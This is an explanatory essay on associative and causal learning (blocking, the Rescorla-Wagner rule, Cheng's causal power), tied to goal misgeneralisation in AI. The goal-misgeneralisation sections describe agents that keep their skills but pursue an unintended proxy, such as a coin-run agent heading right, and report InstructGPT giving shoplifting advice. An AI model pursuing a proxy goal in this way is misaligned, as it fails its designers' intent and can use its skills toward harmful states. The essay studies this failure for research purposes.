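# Associative and causal learning, and what they imply for goal misgeneralisation

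## Background: associations, causes and learned goals

Associative learning is learning that certain events go together, such as a bell and food. Causal learning is learning which events cause others. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far associative learning can explain causal learning in people and other animals. A related problem in artificial intelligence is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. This can happen when two features always occur together in training, because the system then earns its reward whichever one it pursues.

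### Predicting, intervening and knowing the mechanism

A drop in atmospheric pressure causes the mercury in a barometer to fall and, soon afterwards, a storm to arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), which credits the example to Jeffrey (1969), uses it to show that one event can regularly precede another, as the falling mercury precedes the storm, without causing it.

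A sailor who has noticed that storms follow low barometer readings can predict storms without knowing what causes them. Someone who tries to prevent storms by pushing the mercury back up is assuming that low readings cause storms, which is false. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | X) for the probability of a storm (Y) when someone observes a low reading (X), and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of a storm when someone forces the reading low. Suppose that pressure drops on one day in five, that storms follow 80% of drops and occur on 5% of other days, and that the barometer never errs. Then the chance of a storm is 80% when someone observes a low reading. Forcing a low reading on a randomly chosen day doesn't change that day's chance of a storm, which is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%.

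The gap between 80% and 20% comes from confounding. Pressure affects both the barometer reading and the weather, so the two are correlated even though neither affects the other. Once the sailor knows the pressure, the reading adds nothing to the forecast.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes, and can change the outcome only through that variable. *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) gives an example that fails this test. Someone could lower a barometer reading by lowering the atmospheric pressure itself. Storms would follow, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the barometer reading caused them. Woodward avoids this problem by having a randomising device choose the reading. Drug trials use the same method. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer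 influence who does (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

Knowing the mechanism goes beyond knowing that one thing causes another. A meteorologist knows something about the stages between the drop in pressure and the storm, and about how a change at one stage would alter the later ones. Woodward treats this as more detailed causal knowledge, about what would happen if someone intervened on the intermediate stages. This helps explain why people often learn that one thing causes another without knowing how.

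For many purposes, the difference between a correlation and a cause doesn't matter. Woodward argues that a creature that could only watch the world would have no use for a notion of cause, since a stable correlation predicts equally well whatever explains it. The difference matters when the creature manipulates the cue, or when the correlation stops being stable. For example, a working barometer inside a pressurised aircraft cabin is useless for forecasting storms on the ground, because the cabin's air pressure doesn't track the weather below.

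### Two meanings of "associative"

In statistics and computer science, "associative" describes a type of information. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses "associative query" for a question about what one variable indicates about another when nobody intervenes, and contrasts it with an interventional query. The 80% figure above answers an associative query.

In psychology, "associative" usually refers to a theory of how learning works. According to *Does learning history shape the associability of outcomes?*, associative models assume that knowledge consists of links between mental representations of events, and that experience changes the strength of those links. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* contrasts the associative account of causal learning, in which a simple error-correcting process strengthens associations, with a rival account in which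 people first use what they already know about causes to infer whether a causal relation exists, and only then estimate its strength.

Even psychologists switch between the two meanings of "associative". *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* defines associative knowledge as whatever a person could derive from the statistics of cues and outcomes alone, which is the statisticians' meaning. By that definition, knowing that a link is causal counts as non-associative knowledge.

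A neural network learns through many small adjustments to the strengths of its connections, which resembles the learning described by the psychological theory. This does not imply that the trained network can answer only associative queries, because how a system learns and what it ends up knowing are separate questions.

### Conditioning

Most of the evidence about associative learning comes from conditioning experiments. In the type Ivan Pavlov made famous, the experimenter presents a cue that means nothing to the animal at first, such as a bell, and follows it with an outcome that matters to the animal, such as food. After enough pairings, the animal responds to the cue alone, for instance by salivating. If the experimenter then keeps presenting the cue without the outcome, the response fades. Theorists represent the strength of the link between cue and outcome as a number, called the associative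 strength, which they infer from the response.

Edward Thorndike studied instrumental learning, in which the outcome depends on what the animal does. His cats had to solve puzzles, and they repeated the actions that had led to something good. Woodward finds something "cause-like" in this kind of learning. A Pavlovian animal watches one event follow another, whereas an instrumental animal learns what happens when it acts, which is often a fair approximation to an intervention.

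Associative learning depends on more than how often two things occur together. Early theorists thought closeness in time was enough, but Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit the discovery of blocking with ruling this out. Blocking means that an animal learns little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the outcome. An animal can also learn less about a cue when a more noticeable one accompanies it from the start, an effect called overshadowing. Later theories therefore made learning depend on prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome the animal predicted from all the cues present.

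Animals are also sensitive to contingency. *Classical Conditioning* describes contingency in terms of how likely the outcome is when the cue is present and how likely it is when the cue is absent. If the two probabilities are equal, the cue carries no information about the outcome, however many times it has come just before food.

Harris, Gallistel and Holmes (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, measured how the informativeness of a cue affects the number of pairings needed to learn. They trained 14 groups of rats with a small light as the cue and food as the outcome. They measured the light's informativeness as the average time between deliveries of food divided by the average time from light to food, and varied this ratio from 1.5 to 300. Rats with a more informative light needed fewer pairings before they responded to it. Over most of the range, doubling the ratio cut the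 number of pairings by a little over a third; in older experiments with pigeons, it cut the number by about half. Harris and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing nine out of every ten pairings from the schedule, leaving long gaps, meant that the animals needed only a tenth as many pairings to learn. Previous studies with rats and mice had given mixed results, so the exact relationship is less certain than the general finding that animals need fewer pairings when the cue is more informative.

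This makes it harder to show that an animal is reasoning about causes. A rat that ignores a cue because it is redundant or predicts nothing may only be following a good associative rule. Evidence for a causal model has to come from situations where the associative and causal accounts predict different behaviour, and interventions are the obvious candidate.

### Reinforcement learning and changed conditions

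Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning closest to Thorndike's experiments, and part of it descends from conditioning theory. Dudhabhate and Costa trace this descent from the Rescorla-Wagner model, the best-known prediction-error theory of conditioning, to temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. Temporal difference learning applies prediction error to events that unfold in real time. It estimates the value of each situation, which is the reward available there and later, with more distant rewards counting for less.

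An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or a conversation with a user. Its policy, usually a neural network in current systems, is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. The designers supply a reward, a number that scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with good results become more likely. The reward affects the policy only through these adjustments, which do not copy the designers' reward rule into the network. A policy can collect plenty of reward without containing any representation of what the reward was for.

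A distribution shift is a change between the situations an agent is trained in and those it meets later. Richens and Everitt treat a broad class of shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data, such as moving an object, adding noise to a measurement or changing the starting conditions. Some shifts don't fit this description well, such as a change in how someone selects the data. But it shows how the agent's problem resembles the sailor's. A feature that reliably indicated reward during training can stop doing so when something outside the process sets it independently.

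### Goal misgeneralisation

The first formal definition comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Designers train an agent on a reward R, and some aspect of the environment then changes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent now gets low reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward, R′. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ, the path it takes through the environment. The first explanation supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and averages over the candidates:

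p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Here η_agt(R) is the prior probability of each reward function. The alternative is that the agent is a "device", which follows a policy without aiming at anything. p_dev(τ) averages over possible devices in the same way. A policy misgeneralises its goal when its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there.

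Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system. They add the requirement that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Its actual behaviour must fail at that goal while succeeding at some other one. They attribute goals purely from behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally or "want" anything, and several goals may fit the same behaviour equally well.

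In the standard example, from Langosco and colleagues, an agent learns to reach a coin that always sits at the far right of a game level. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent still runs to the far right.

This differs from a misspecified reward. If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand wall, the fault would lie in their instructions. Shah and colleagues use the term specification gaming only when the feedback itself is wrong. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but underspecified, because it fits more than one goal. Real systems are not always easy to classify. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible case of goal misgeneralisation, because OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first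 during training, and they may have rewarded such answers.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loss of competence. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a pit when the level changes has failed to carry over its skills, and the damage tends to be limited. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

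### Two features, one reward

Neither definition predicts which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they explain the learned goal mainly by inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. They expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or yield reward more often. That is a reasonable guess, but it leaves open the main question of what decides which feature an agent pursues when two earn the same reward in training.

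For about a century, conditioning researchers have studied a similar question about what an animal learns when two cues predict the same outcome. In their accounts, this depends on how noticeable each cue is, which one the animal met first and what else was present at the time. Any of these factors could plausibly matter for a neural network too.

Only a few papers connect the two literatures directly. One is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which draws on Rescorla's work on associative learning to build a simple model of how agents in small mazes come to prefer some objects over others. Its evidence comes from one network architecture and one type of task. Much of the remaining case has to rest on argument from results that psychologists and machine learning researchers obtained separately, and similar results are weak evidence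 of a similar mechanism. The analogy also has a gap, because a conditioned rat's association concerns what will happen next, while a goal concerns what an agent steers towards. Connecting the two requires a further claim about how a learner's predictions of reward shape its choices.

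## Learning from prediction error: overshadowing and blocking

In the 1920s Ivan Pavlov reported that when he presented a strong cue and a weak cue together with the same outcome, his dogs later responded to the strong cue and ignored the weak one. They did respond to the weak cue if he trained it by itself. This is overshadowing, the oldest known example of cue competition, in which what an animal learns about one cue depends on which other cues came with it. Forty years later the psychologist Leon Kamin asked whether an animal's previous training could have a similar effect, even when the two cues were about equally strong.

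### Kamin's experiments

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. Four times a day, a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock, whatever the rat was doing. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear with a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue has no effect, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stops pressing completely during the cue.

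The cues were an 80-decibel white noise and an overhead light in an otherwise dark chamber. Every training trial ended in shock, and Kamin then tested each group with the light alone.

| Training | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of noise and light together | .45 |
| 8 trials of noise and light together | .05 |
| 8 trials of noise and light together, then 16 of noise | .25 |
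| 24 trials of noise | .44 |

The first two groups had the same eight pairings of light and shock. The rats without earlier training feared the light, but those that had already learned about the noise hardly reacted to the light, an effect called blocking. The ratio for these pretrained rats was almost the same as that of rats for which the light had never come before a shock.

The blocked rats had also received 16 more shocks than the second group. The third group received the same number of shocks and the same number of trials of each type as the blocked rats, and differed only in the order of the trials. Its rats feared the light less than the second group did, which Kamin attributed to the four extra days between their last experience of the light and the test, but they still feared it more than the blocked rats did. Kamin got the same pattern when he swapped the roles of light and noise.

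His own data ruled out his first explanation, that a rat attending to the noise fails to notice the light. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 on the first trial with the light added, before that trial's shock, so the rats had noticed the light. They could also use the light when it gave them new information. After a single trial in which no shock followed the noise and light together, they began to treat the combination as safer than the noise alone.

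In the blocking experiment the light was redundant, because the noise already predicted the shock. Kamin then made the light informative by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light, and the rats learned to fear it (.14). Rats that had received the 4-milliamp shock from the beginning still showed blocking (.36), so learning depended on the change in the shock rather than its strength. To explain all these results, he suggested that an outcome produces learning only if it surprises the animal.

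Blocking could be partial. Kamin, in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, reports a ratio of .26 when only four noise trials preceded the trials with both cues. The ratio stayed at .45 when the number of trials with both cues was tripled from 8 to 24.

Kamin found overshadowing in rats with no earlier training. After 16 trials with the light and the 80-decibel noise together, the ratios were .05 for the light and .25 for the noise. After eight trials with a 50-decibel noise instead, they were .03 and .42, so the light had almost completely overshadowed the fainter noise. Kamin suggested that overshadowing is a small-scale form of blocking, in which the rat learns about the stronger cue first and the outcome stops being surprising before the rat has learned much about the weaker one. Consistent with this, overshadowing disappeared when he used the 4-milliamp shock, which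 makes rats learn quickly about any cue.

### Relative validity

Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price showed in 1968 that learning about a cue can be weakened even if the cue never appears with a stronger or better-trained one. Quigley and Haselgrove (2023), in *Overshadowing, but not relative validity, between the elements of an outcome*, describe the design. In one condition, cues A and X together always lead to the outcome, and cues B and X together never do. In the other condition, each pair leads to the outcome half the time. X therefore comes before the outcome on half of its trials in both conditions.

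Animals learn less about X in the first condition, where A and B fully predict whether the outcome occurs. Wagner and colleagues found this in rats, with both food and shock, and in rabbits that learned to close an eyelid. Other researchers have since found it in pigeons and in people's judgements of causes. A theory based only on how often X and the outcome occur together cannot explain the difference, because that frequency is the same in both conditions.

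### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea of surprise into a formula in 1972. After each trial, the associative strength of every cue i that was present changes by

ΔV_i = α_i × β × (λ − ΣV)

- V_i is the associative strength of cue i, and ΔV_i is the change in it.
- α_i is the salience of cue i, between 0 and 1.
- β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, also between 0 and 1. It may take one value when the outcome occurs and another when it doesn't.
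- λ is the greatest associative strength that the outcome can support. It is 0 on trials without the outcome.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, including cue i.

The term in brackets is the prediction error. In their paper on *PALMS*, a program for simulating theories of conditioning, Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) identify the sum as the crucial innovation. Earlier rules subtracted only the cue's own strength, so each cue's strength would rise to λ whichever other cues were present. The new rule has the same form as gradient descent on squared error, the basic method for training neural networks.

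The table below applies the rule with β = 0.5 and λ = 1. In the first case, a cue with salience 0.4 appears alone. In the second, cues with saliences 0.4 and 0.1 appear together from the start. In the third, a cue with salience 0.4 appears alone for 16 trials, which brings its associative strength to 0.972, and then appears with a new cue of equal salience.

| Trial | One cue alone | Pair: salience 0.4 | Pair: salience 0.1 | Pretrained cue | New cue |
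|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.977 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.088 | 0.981 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.463 | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.547 | 0.137 | 0.984 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 0.720 | 0.180 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.014 |

For the cue alone, the first error is 1, so the first gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. The next error is 0.8, so the next gain is 0.16. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, which produces the familiar learning curve that rises fast and then flattens.

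When two cues appear together, both gain associative strength from the same prediction error, and the salient cue gains four times as much as the other on every trial. Learning stops when their strengths sum to 1, so they end at 0.8 and 0.2. The salient cue has overshadowed the weaker one, which would have reached 1 by itself, given enough trials.

In the third case, pretraining the old cue leaves an error of only 0.028. The two cues share this equally, so the new cue ends at 0.014. Without the pretraining, it would have reached 0.49 after eight trials. If the old cue had only four trials alone, it would reach 0.59, leaving an error of 0.41 to share, and the new cue would end at about 0.2. Kamin found this kind of partial blocking after four noise trials.

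### Correlated cues and confounded cues

The rule can distinguish a cue that brings the outcome from one that merely accompanies that cue, as long as some trials contain one without the other. Suppose A always brings the outcome and X usually appears with A. If they are equally salient, training them together gives each a strength of 0.5. When X then appears alone and nothing follows, the error is −0.5 and X drops to 0.4. On the next trial with both cues, their strengths sum to 0.9, so the error is 0.1 and each gains 0.02, which leaves A at 0.52 and X at 0.42. As such trials continue, A gains strength and X loses it, because only the values 1 for A and 0 for X leave no error on either type of trial. If trials with only one of the cues are rarer, learning is slower but ends at the same values.

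If the cues are perfectly confounded, there are no such trials. Any pair of strengths that adds up to 1 predicts the outcome perfectly, so the rule stops at the first one it reaches. Because gains are always proportional to salience, that point is

final V_i = starting V_i + (α_i / Σα) × (λ − starting ΣV)

where Σα is the sum of the saliences of the cues present. The first term is the learner's history and the second is the cue's share of whatever remained to be learned. Nothing in the formula depends on which cue causes the outcome, and further training of the same kind changes nothing.

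What an animal has already learned can matter more than how noticeable a cue is. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) gives the example of a squirrel that looks for fallen fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in some seasons, a strong smell. A squirrel that first meets the tree when it has no smell learns to use the shape and later ignores the smell, although the smell is more noticeable. Suppose that the shape has a salience of 0.1 and has already reached an associative strength of 0.9 when the smell, with a salience of 0.4, appears. The smell gains four fifths of the remaining 0.1 and ends at 0.08, while the shape ends at 0.92.

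Relative validity is a harder case for the rule. When A and X together bring the outcome and B and X together do not, equally salient cues end with associative strengths of 2/3 for A, 1/3 for X and −1/3 for B. The negative value means B signals the absence of the outcome. When each pair brings the outcome half the time, X also averages about 1/3 if β is the same on all trials, so the rule predicts no difference in X between the conditions. Wagner and colleagues did find a difference, which the rule predicts only if learning is faster on trials with the outcome. If β is twice as large on those trials, X averages about 4/9 in the second condition and still ends at 1/3 in the first.

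With that repair, the rule makes learning faster on trials with the outcome, as relative validity requires. *The fate of redundant cues* argues that the rule then cannot produce the redundancy effect, in which rats respond more to a blocked cue than to the X of the A-and-B design. The rule also implies that overshadowing should last however long training continues, because learning stops at 0.8 and 0.2. But Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite an experiment with rats in which overshadowing shrank with extended training. They list other conditions that weaken it, including longer cues, shorter gaps between trials and a looser relationship between cue and outcome.

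### Theories in which attention changes

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, α is fixed. Two later theories let it change with experience, in opposite directions.

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals come to attend to the best available predictor. In the version of this theory that Fixman and colleagues simulate, a cue's α rises if the cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues present do, and falls if it predicts worse. When a light is added to a noise that already fully predicts the outcome, the noise's prediction error is 0 and the light's is 1. The light's α therefore falls, and the theory explains blocking as the animal learning to ignore the light.

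John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain, because there is nothing more to learn about the others. In a later revision of their theory, the new α after each trial is

γ × |λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ) × old α

where γ sets how much weight the latest trial gets. With a fully trained noise present, the error is close to 0. If γ is 0.5, the light's α roughly halves with each trial, and learning about the light soon stops.

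Both theories allow the animal to learn something about the light on the first trial, before its attention has changed. One of Kamin's experiments fits this. He gave blocked rats four more trials in which the light alone came before the shock, and they learned to fear it faster than rats that had never had the light before (an average ratio of .28 against .38), so blocking had not been complete. Rats that had experienced only one trial of light and noise together did just as well as rats that had experienced eight, so all the learning about the light had happened on the first of those trials. However, later researchers found that even a single trial with both cues can produce blocking, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts and Mackintosh's theory does not.

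Kamin also found that an unexpected second shock, five seconds after the first, let rats learn about the added light. The extra shock did not speed up learning in rats without earlier training, so it wasn't simply acting as a stronger outcome. He could not tell whether the surprise made the rats think back over what had just happened or more alert on the trials that followed. The second possibility is close to Pearce and Hall's theory.

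Mackintosh predicts that a cue that has reliably predicted an outcome will form new associations quickly, whereas Pearce and Hall predict that it will form them slowly. Fixman and colleagues note that experiments support both theories, and their program includes a hybrid by Mike Le Pelley that multiplies the two kinds of attention.

Some evidence from people favours attention over prediction error. Greenaway and Livesey (2020), in *Can We Set Aside Previous Experience in a Familiar Causal Scenario?*, asked 124 students to work out which foods made an imaginary patient ill. Some foods with a moderate reputation for causing allergies appeared with notorious ones, and others with foods that few people suspect. The students remembered the links between moderate foods and symptoms less well when a notorious food had been present, even when the instructions told them to ignore what they knew about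 allergies. If prediction error had caused this effect, an unexpected symptom, such as a rash from a food that people associate with stomach ache, should have weakened it. The unexpected symptoms made little difference, so Greenaway and Livesey think the effect arose because the notorious foods attracted attention.

In her doctoral thesis, *Prediction error and cognitive control in human causal learning*, Greenaway (2024) found that instructions could reduce blocking in people's causal judgements but hardly changed their memory for the associations. People's causal judgements are therefore an imperfect guide to the associations they have stored.

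### Competition at the time of the test

According to the comparator hypothesis, which Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel set out in 1988, cues do not compete during learning. The rat associates the noise and the light with the shock and with each other. When the light appears alone at the test, it reminds the rat of the shock both directly and through the noise. The stronger the direct link is relative to the indirect one, the more the rat responds to the light. In a blocked rat the indirect link is very strong, so the rat does not respond.

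This account and the Rescorla-Wagner rule predict different results if the experimenter now presents the noise repeatedly without shock until the rat stops fearing it. Under this account, the comparison changes and fear of the light should appear. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the light's strength cannot change on trials where the light is absent. Experiments have given conflicting results. Kamin tried this procedure and blocking remained. In 1999 Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported that responding to the blocked cue recovered, but Holland reported the same year that it did not.

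*Blocking Is Not 'Pure' Cue Competition* uses two experiments with rats to propose that earlier training with one cue may interfere with what the rat remembers about the other, in addition to any competition while the two appear together. The experiments found effects like renewal, the return of a faded response when the surroundings change, which suggests that the rats had learned something about the blocked cue but didn't show it.

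An animal that never learned about a cue needs new training before it can use that cue, but if it learned about the cue without showing it, that learning can affect its behaviour as soon as circumstances change. A single test with the light alone cannot distinguish these cases.

### How dependable is blocking?

*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments with rats and mice, none of which produced a statistically significant blocking effect. Textbooks had for decades treated blocking as one of the firmest findings in psychology. The 15 were almost all the animal blocking experiments that the senior author had run or supervised since 2004, so the group had not picked out its failures. They used both food and shock, and took place in three laboratories, two in Belgium and one in California.

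Before the trials with cues A and X together, Maes and colleagues trained their control animals that a third cue, B, predicted the outcome. Kamin's main control group had no earlier training, so those rats first met the shock during the trials with both cues. Maes and colleagues point out that animals may get used to an outcome, which would weaken learning in the experimental group even without competition between cues. Kamin's data partly address this concern. His rats learned about the noise alone just as quickly after earlier training with the light alone as without it, so the earlier shocks do not seem to have dulled later learning in his procedure.

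The last of the 15 experiments replicated a successful study by Taylor and colleagues as closely as possible, using 60 rats and a preregistered plan. It found no blocking, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the control rats also barely responded to X, leaving almost no response for blocking to reduce.

Maes and colleagues also combined the experiments in a Bayesian analysis. The results were about eight times more probable if there was no blocking effect than if there was one. When they added 11 blocking effects from earlier successful studies by members of their group, the combined evidence favoured blocking by more than 100 to 1. They concluded that blocking is real but much harder to obtain than the published record suggests, partly because researchers tend not to publish failures.

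Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of the failures should have been expected. In ten of the experiments, A and X came from the same sense, such as a tone and a clicker. Several newer theories hold that animals tend to treat two similar cues as a single new event. A rat then applies only part of what it learned about the tone to the tone and clicker together, so the outcome remains somewhat surprising and blocking is weak. Three of the other five experiments had the problem that control animals hardly responded, which leaves two unexplained failures, both with mice. Soto acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had directly tested the prediction about similar cues.

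In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered that other laboratories had often found blocking with cues from the same sense. The theories predict a complete absence of blocking only under extreme assumptions, and they provide no way to tell in advance when those assumptions hold. Two of the three models that Soto simulated also predict weak responses to X, whereas the animals in these ten experiments responded strongly. Maes and colleagues estimated that each experiment had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the size found in similar published studies. If that is right, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But the estimate relies on published effect sizes, which are probably too large if failures go unpublished, as the group suspects.

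Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, defended Kamin on other grounds. Kamin had chosen two cues that rats learned about equally fast, and neither cue affected learning about the other. In the first three experiments by Maes and colleagues, tones seem to have been far more salient than lights for the mice. When X was a tone, both groups feared it strongly, and when X was a light, neither group did. Kamin also analysed only the first test trial, while Maes and colleagues averaged over as many as ten trials without the outcome, during which responses fade and groups become more alike. This averaging would shrink a real difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all 15 failures.

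Blocking can depend on the type of cue and how long it is pretrained. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, trained mice with food. A visual cue blocked learning about a second cue after 200 pretraining trials but not after 80. A sound blocked learning after either amount. For the visual cue, blocking required training that continued well after the mice's responses had stopped increasing. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, these extra trials have almost no effect because the prediction error is already close to zero, so a rule with fixed cue salience does not explain why they helped.

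Some experiments with people still fail to produce blocking. In 2025 *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reported no blocking among healthy adults who learned to navigate a virtual water maze. The landmarks were all visual, so Soto's explanation may apply, but the paper also says that the type and stability of the cues, the instructions and the person's strategy affect whether blocking occurs in spatial tasks. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict from an experiment's design whether it will produce blocking.

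## Causal power: estimating how strongly a cause works

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives each cue a single number, its associative strength. In the 1980s some psychologists began using that number to model people's judgements of how strongly a possible cause (the cue) produces an effect (the outcome). Patricia Cheng argued in the 1990s that people are instead trying to estimate causal power, which nobody can observe directly.

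### Contingency and power

The standard measure of how far a possible cause c and an effect e vary together is

ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | not c)

If 90% of patients who take a medicine get a headache, against 80% of patients who don't take it, then ΔP (delta-P) is 0.1.

A positive ΔP may come from confounding. In the barometer example, ΔP for a low reading is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, although the reading has no effect on storms.

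Causal power is the probability that c, when present, produces e by itself. To estimate it, Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, groups all the other causes of e, known and unknown, into one background cause, a, and makes four assumptions:

- When c is present it produces e with probability p, and when a is present it produces e with some probability of its own. Nothing else affects e, so nothing in the background prevents it.
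- The two causes act independently. Each has the same chance of producing e whether or not the other one does.
- The power of each cause does not depend on how often the causes occur.
- The background cause is equally common with and without c, so there is no confounding.

Without c, only the background can produce the effect, so the base rate b = P(e | not c) measures how often it does so. With c, the effect occurs if either cause produces it. The probability that at least one of two independent events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the product:

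P(e | c) = p + b − pb

Subtracting b from both sides gives ΔP = p(1 − b), and therefore

p = ΔP / (1 − P(e | not c))

The learner need not know what the other causes are or how strong they are, because the base rate already includes their contribution.

The denominator is the share of cases in which c could make a visible difference. Suppose 100 patients take the medicine and 90 get headaches, when 80 would have had one anyway. The medicine caused headaches in 10 of the 20 patients who would not otherwise have had one, so its power is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Now suppose 10 of the 100 patients get headaches, when none would have had one otherwise. ΔP is still 0.1, but the medicine caused headaches in only 10 of the 100 patients who would not otherwise have had one, so its power is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1.

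For a cause that prevents the effect, p is the probability that c stops an effect that would otherwise have occurred. The other assumptions stay the same. The effect now occurs when the background produces it and c fails to stop it, so P(e | c) = b(1 − p), and

p = −ΔP / P(e | not c)

A drug that cuts the headache rate from 100% to 75% has a preventive power of 0.25. One that cuts it from 50% to 25% has the same ΔP but prevents half of the headaches, so its power is 0.5. For a given ΔP, a higher base rate therefore implies a stronger productive cause but a weaker preventive one.

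The no-confounding assumption is the hardest to check, because an unknown cause may accompany c. Cheng says the best way to satisfy it is to manipulate c, as an intervention does. Cheng and Novick (2005) also note that their work on causal learning covers only causes and effects that are either present or absent.

### Unknown is different from zero

Cheng went to a doctor with suspected food allergies. The doctor made a grid of scratches on her back and put a different food on each one, and hives came up at every spot. But hives also came up where her skin was scratched without any food, because she was allergic to the scratches themselves. ΔP was therefore 0 for every food, yet the doctor couldn't conclude that the foods were harmless. When the effect always occurs even without the cause, the formula for causal power gives 0 / 0, which is undefined. Preventive power is also undefined when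 the effect never occurs without the cause, as when a researcher tests a headache drug on people who never have headaches.

A blocked cue can be in the same position as the foods. If A always brings the outcome, and A and B together always bring it too, then B's ΔP with A present is 1 − 1 = 0 and its power is 0 / 0. B might do nothing or be as strong as A. The Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves B with an associative strength near zero, the same strength as a cue the learner has never met. A strength near zero could therefore mean that the learner has tested the cue and found it useless, or that the learner knows nothing about it.

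Cheng reports a 1995 experiment with Fratianne that tested whether people make this distinction. Participants learned, for example, which chemicals in fertilisers caused a root fungus in plants. They rated each chemical from −100 (certain that it is not a cause) to +100 (certain that it is), with 0 for no confidence either way. The blocked chemical's average rating was −20. Two other chemicals also had a ΔP of 0, but participants had seen that adding them to otherwise harmless conditions did not produce the fungus. These averaged −88 and −91. Participants were therefore much less sure about the blocked chemical, although they still leaned towards "not a cause" on average.

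People can rule out a blocked cue as a cause if the outcome had room to increase. According to *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, blocking is stronger when participants believe that two causes together produce a larger effect than either alone. Someone who believes this can infer that beans are harmless if eating apples and beans together causes an allergic reaction no worse than eating apples alone.

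Causal power is even harder to determine when cues are confounded. Suppose that A and B always appear together, and that the outcome follows them 80% of the time and never occurs without them. With equal salience and a constant learning rate, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives each an average strength of 0.4. Under Cheng's assumptions, the data imply only that (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) = 0.2. A could have a power of 0.8 and B none, or the reverse, or both could have a power of about 0.55. More trials of the same kind would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not narrow these possibilities. Cheng expects a reasoner in this situation to withhold judgement or, if forced to answer, to answer with less confidence. The coin and the right-hand wall in the game level described earlier are confounded in this way throughout training. An agent that represented the value of each as unknown would have a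 reason to look for a level that separates them, whereas an agent that stored only a strength for each would not.

### When the Rescorla-Wagner rule settles on ΔP

To apply the rule to a single possible cause, theorists treat the surroundings as a second cue that is present on every trial. On trials without c, the strength of the surroundings moves towards P(e | not c). On trials with c, the sum of the two strengths moves towards P(e | c). The strength of c therefore settles, on average, at the difference between these probabilities, ΔP. Both medicines that raise the headache rate by 10 points end with a strength of 0.1, although their causal powers are 0.5 and 0.1.

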